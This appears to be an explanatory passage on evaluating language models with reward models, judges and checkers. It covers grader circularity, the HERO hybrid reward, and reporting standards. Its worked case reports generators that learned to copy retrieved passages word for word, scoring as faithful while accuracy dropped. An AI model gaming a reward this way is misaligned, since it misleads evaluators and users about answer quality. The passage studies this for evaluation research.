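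Even a careful study can be circular if a model is evaluated against reference labels it helped produce. In the *R-Align* results, Gemini 3 Pro has by far the fewest spurious verdicts, but it also wrote the reference explanations and decided which reasoning matched them. Its 1.7% rate of spurious verdicts on RewardBench 2 therefore mostly reflects its agreement with itself. The comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B doesn't have this problem, since neither model is related to Gemini.

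The obvious remedy is to use an independent grader. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) re-checked a comparison between two training methods with a language model that hadn't served as the main judge. The new judge chose one method's outputs in 42 of 80 pairs, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%, so the check did not confirm an advantage. The paper calls the check inconclusive and notes that the new judge belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the models under test. On tasks with an answer key, a checker is a much better independent grader.

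### Worked case: answers that copy their sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages and a language model answers from them. Developers often grade such answers for faithfulness, the share of an answer's statements that the passages support. This requires no reference answer. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained generators with rewards based on word overlap, which takes little compute to measure, as stand-ins for the criteria that judges of such answers score. Nagori then audited the results against known answers.

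Many of the trained generators learned to copy the passages word for word. A judge that sees no reference would rate a copied passage highly because it is perfectly faithful, even though it may not answer the question. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, generators trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged 21% accuracy when only answers they stated themselves counted, down from 51% before training. Across twelve retrained generators, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74).

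The faithfulness judge is probably right that the passages support the copied text, whereas a checker that rejects 45° for $\pi/4$ is itself wrong. The evaluator errs by taking the judge's score as evidence that the answer is correct, since a generator can copy text that the passages support but that doesn't correctly answer the question.

RAGAS, a popular tool for this kind of grading, returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of the answers from generators that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original model's answers to the same questions. If a generator averages 0.95 on its scored answers but 35% of its answers have no score, its average over all answers could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.97.

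RAGAS also did poorly in a much smaller test in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. It scored all twenty hand-labelled responses below 1, including five in which the author found no unsupported claims. If any score below 1 counts as flagging an unsupported claim, RAGAS agreed with the author on 15 of the 20 responses, the same as a grader that flags everything.

Penalizing bad formatting, a common fix, made the copying worse in Nagori's experiments. Generators copied at a rate of 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 when the pipeline only cleaned the outputs. The copying did less damage when a generator stated its answer first, because the answer survived and the copied text only cluttered the output. Nagori trained on word overlap instead of a reward model's scores, so the audit shows what a reference-free judge can miss, but doesn't measure how often training on a learned reward model leads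 to copying.

### When a reward model is the better choice

A reward model is most useful where no checker can verify the answer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) offers encouraging evidence that a judge can still provide useful rewards without reference answers. It trained a language model on mathematics problems with rewards from a judge that never saw the reference answers, and compared this with using the answer key and with random rewards. It then measured how many of the 500 problems in MATH-500 the model could solve in four attempts.

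| Reward | Problems gained | Problems lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without references | 31 | 15 | +16 |
| Answer key | 32 | 12 | +20 |
| Random | 25 | 22 | +3 |

Rewards from the judge worked nearly as well as rewards from the answer key. They also worked better than random rewards, an important comparison because random rewards alone have raised some models' scores on this benchmark. The paper argues that the method could supply rewards for problems that have no reference answer. That is plausible for similar mathematics, but the experiment needed an answer key to establish the judge's quality. Without one, an evaluator has to rely on expert labels for a sample of the problems, or on their similarity to problems where the judge has passed a test.

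Reward models are also useful where a checker exists but doesn't measure something that matters. Two solutions can reach the same correct answer, one in six clear lines and the other in four confusing pages, and both will pass the checker. Its results therefore can't show whether a student would learn more from one of them. A reward model's preference is some evidence, provided that its developer has tested it against students' or teachers' choices and made sure that the preference isn't due only to a bias toward certain styles.

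### Using both

HERO, the training method introduced in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, lets the checker decide whether an answer is right and the reward model decide how good it is within that verdict. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers and the checker sorts them into accepted and rejected ones. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores inside each group, so that the lowest score $r_{\min}$ and highest score $r_{\max}$ become the ends of a narrow range:

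$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha\,\dfrac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}} & \text{rejected}\\[2ex] 1-\beta+2\beta\,\dfrac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}} & \text{accepted}\end{cases}$$

The published formula adds a tiny constant to each denominator to prevent division by zero. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, accepted answers with reward-model scores of 2 and 6 get rewards of 0.95 and 1.05. Rejected answers with scores of 1 and 7 get −0.05 and 0.05, so the answer that scored 7 still gets a much lower reward than both accepted ones. The rescaling also removes the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores for each prompt.

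Finally, HERO multiplies the rewards by a weight between 0.5 and 2. The weight is higher for prompts where the reward model's scores vary more, since these prompts are more likely to show a useful difference between answers.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model with AceMath-7B-RM alone, with Math-Verify alone, and with HERO, which combines the two. For the results below on hard-to-check problems, GPT-4o compared the answers with reference answers.

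| Grader in training | Trained on easy-to-check problems: easy tests | Same training: hard tests | Trained on hard-to-check problems: easy tests | Same training: hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.2% | 47.1% | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Checker | 58.3% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

HERO scored highest in every column. On a weaker starting model, it also outscored both alternatives, by 2.0 to 5.6 points on average. The checker alone was better than the reward model when answers were easy to check. When answers were hard to check, training with the checker alone slightly lowered accuracy on the easy-to-check tests.

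Most of HERO's benefit seems to come from ranking the rejected answers. If all the answers to a prompt fail, the policy learns nothing from a checker alone, but HERO still scores some of them higher than others. This is risky because algorithms that divide by the standard deviation of the rewards turn even a spread of 0.05 into a full-sized signal, so the reward model alone determines what the policy learns from those prompts. HERO also can't fully correct the checker's false negatives, because a correct answer that the checker wrongly rejects gets a reward of at most 0.05 in the example, far less than any accepted answer.

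RewardAgent (Peng et al., 2025) instead adds correctness signals to a preference score. In a simple sum, a wrong answer with a preference score of 6 and no credit for correctness scores higher than a correct one with a preference score of 2 and one point of credit. To prevent this, the weight on correctness has to exceed the largest gap in preference scores. But a sum also lets a strong preference outweigh a mistaken check, which is useful when the checks are unreliable. *Hybrid Reinforcement* found that naively blending the two signals tended to make training unstable.

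An evaluator comparing two models can apply HERO's ordering without combining the checker's and reward model's scores. The checker measures each model's share of correct answers, and the reward model then compares their answers on the prompts both got right. Those prompts will be easier than average, but the evaluator can report correctness and preference separately.

### What to report about a grader

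A published score needs enough information for readers to judge the claim drawn from it. The evidence depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence to report |
|---|---|
| This output is correct | Both error rates at the threshold in use, measured on outputs from the same model to similar prompts |
| People would prefer this output | Agreement with votes from the intended users, and how often those users agree with one another |
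| Model A is better than model B | Error rates and the graded share for each model, and an interval that allows for several outputs per prompt |

The report should also state exactly what the grader saw. In *MARO* (2026), two versions of a question-answering system gave identical answers to 100 questions, but the judge saw a record of how each version had worked as well as its answers. The judge scored five of the identical pairs differently, each time favouring the same version. Those five differences accounted for the whole gap between the two versions' scores on the answerable questions.

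More information doesn't always make a judge better. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used several OpenAI models to grade 120 labelled conversations, with and without showing them the policy document that the customer-service agent had to follow. The document made no difference to a weaker judge and made the strongest one too strict. An error rate measured with one prompt therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

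*A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proposes fixing the candidate passages, the amount of evidence, the answer length, the generator and the prompt before comparing retrieval systems. Otherwise a higher score may come from a longer answer instead of better retrieval.

Evaluators should disclose any connection between the grader and the models it grades, including a shared base model, shared training data, or use of the grader for training or selection. If a connection exists, they should repeat the main comparison with an unrelated grader or a checker. They should also report the version details needed to repeat the grading.

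Agreement figures should also come with a measure of how far to trust a judge's most confident scores. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that was asked, about a German fantasy text, which dragons nest by a certain sea. The system named the right species and quoted the source, but the judge scored the answer 1, the lowest score, while a human reviewer scored it 4. The paper observes that most validations, including its own, report how often a judge agrees with people but not whether its most confident scores are its most accurate. People can measure this by checking a sample of outputs at each score level, including the lowest.
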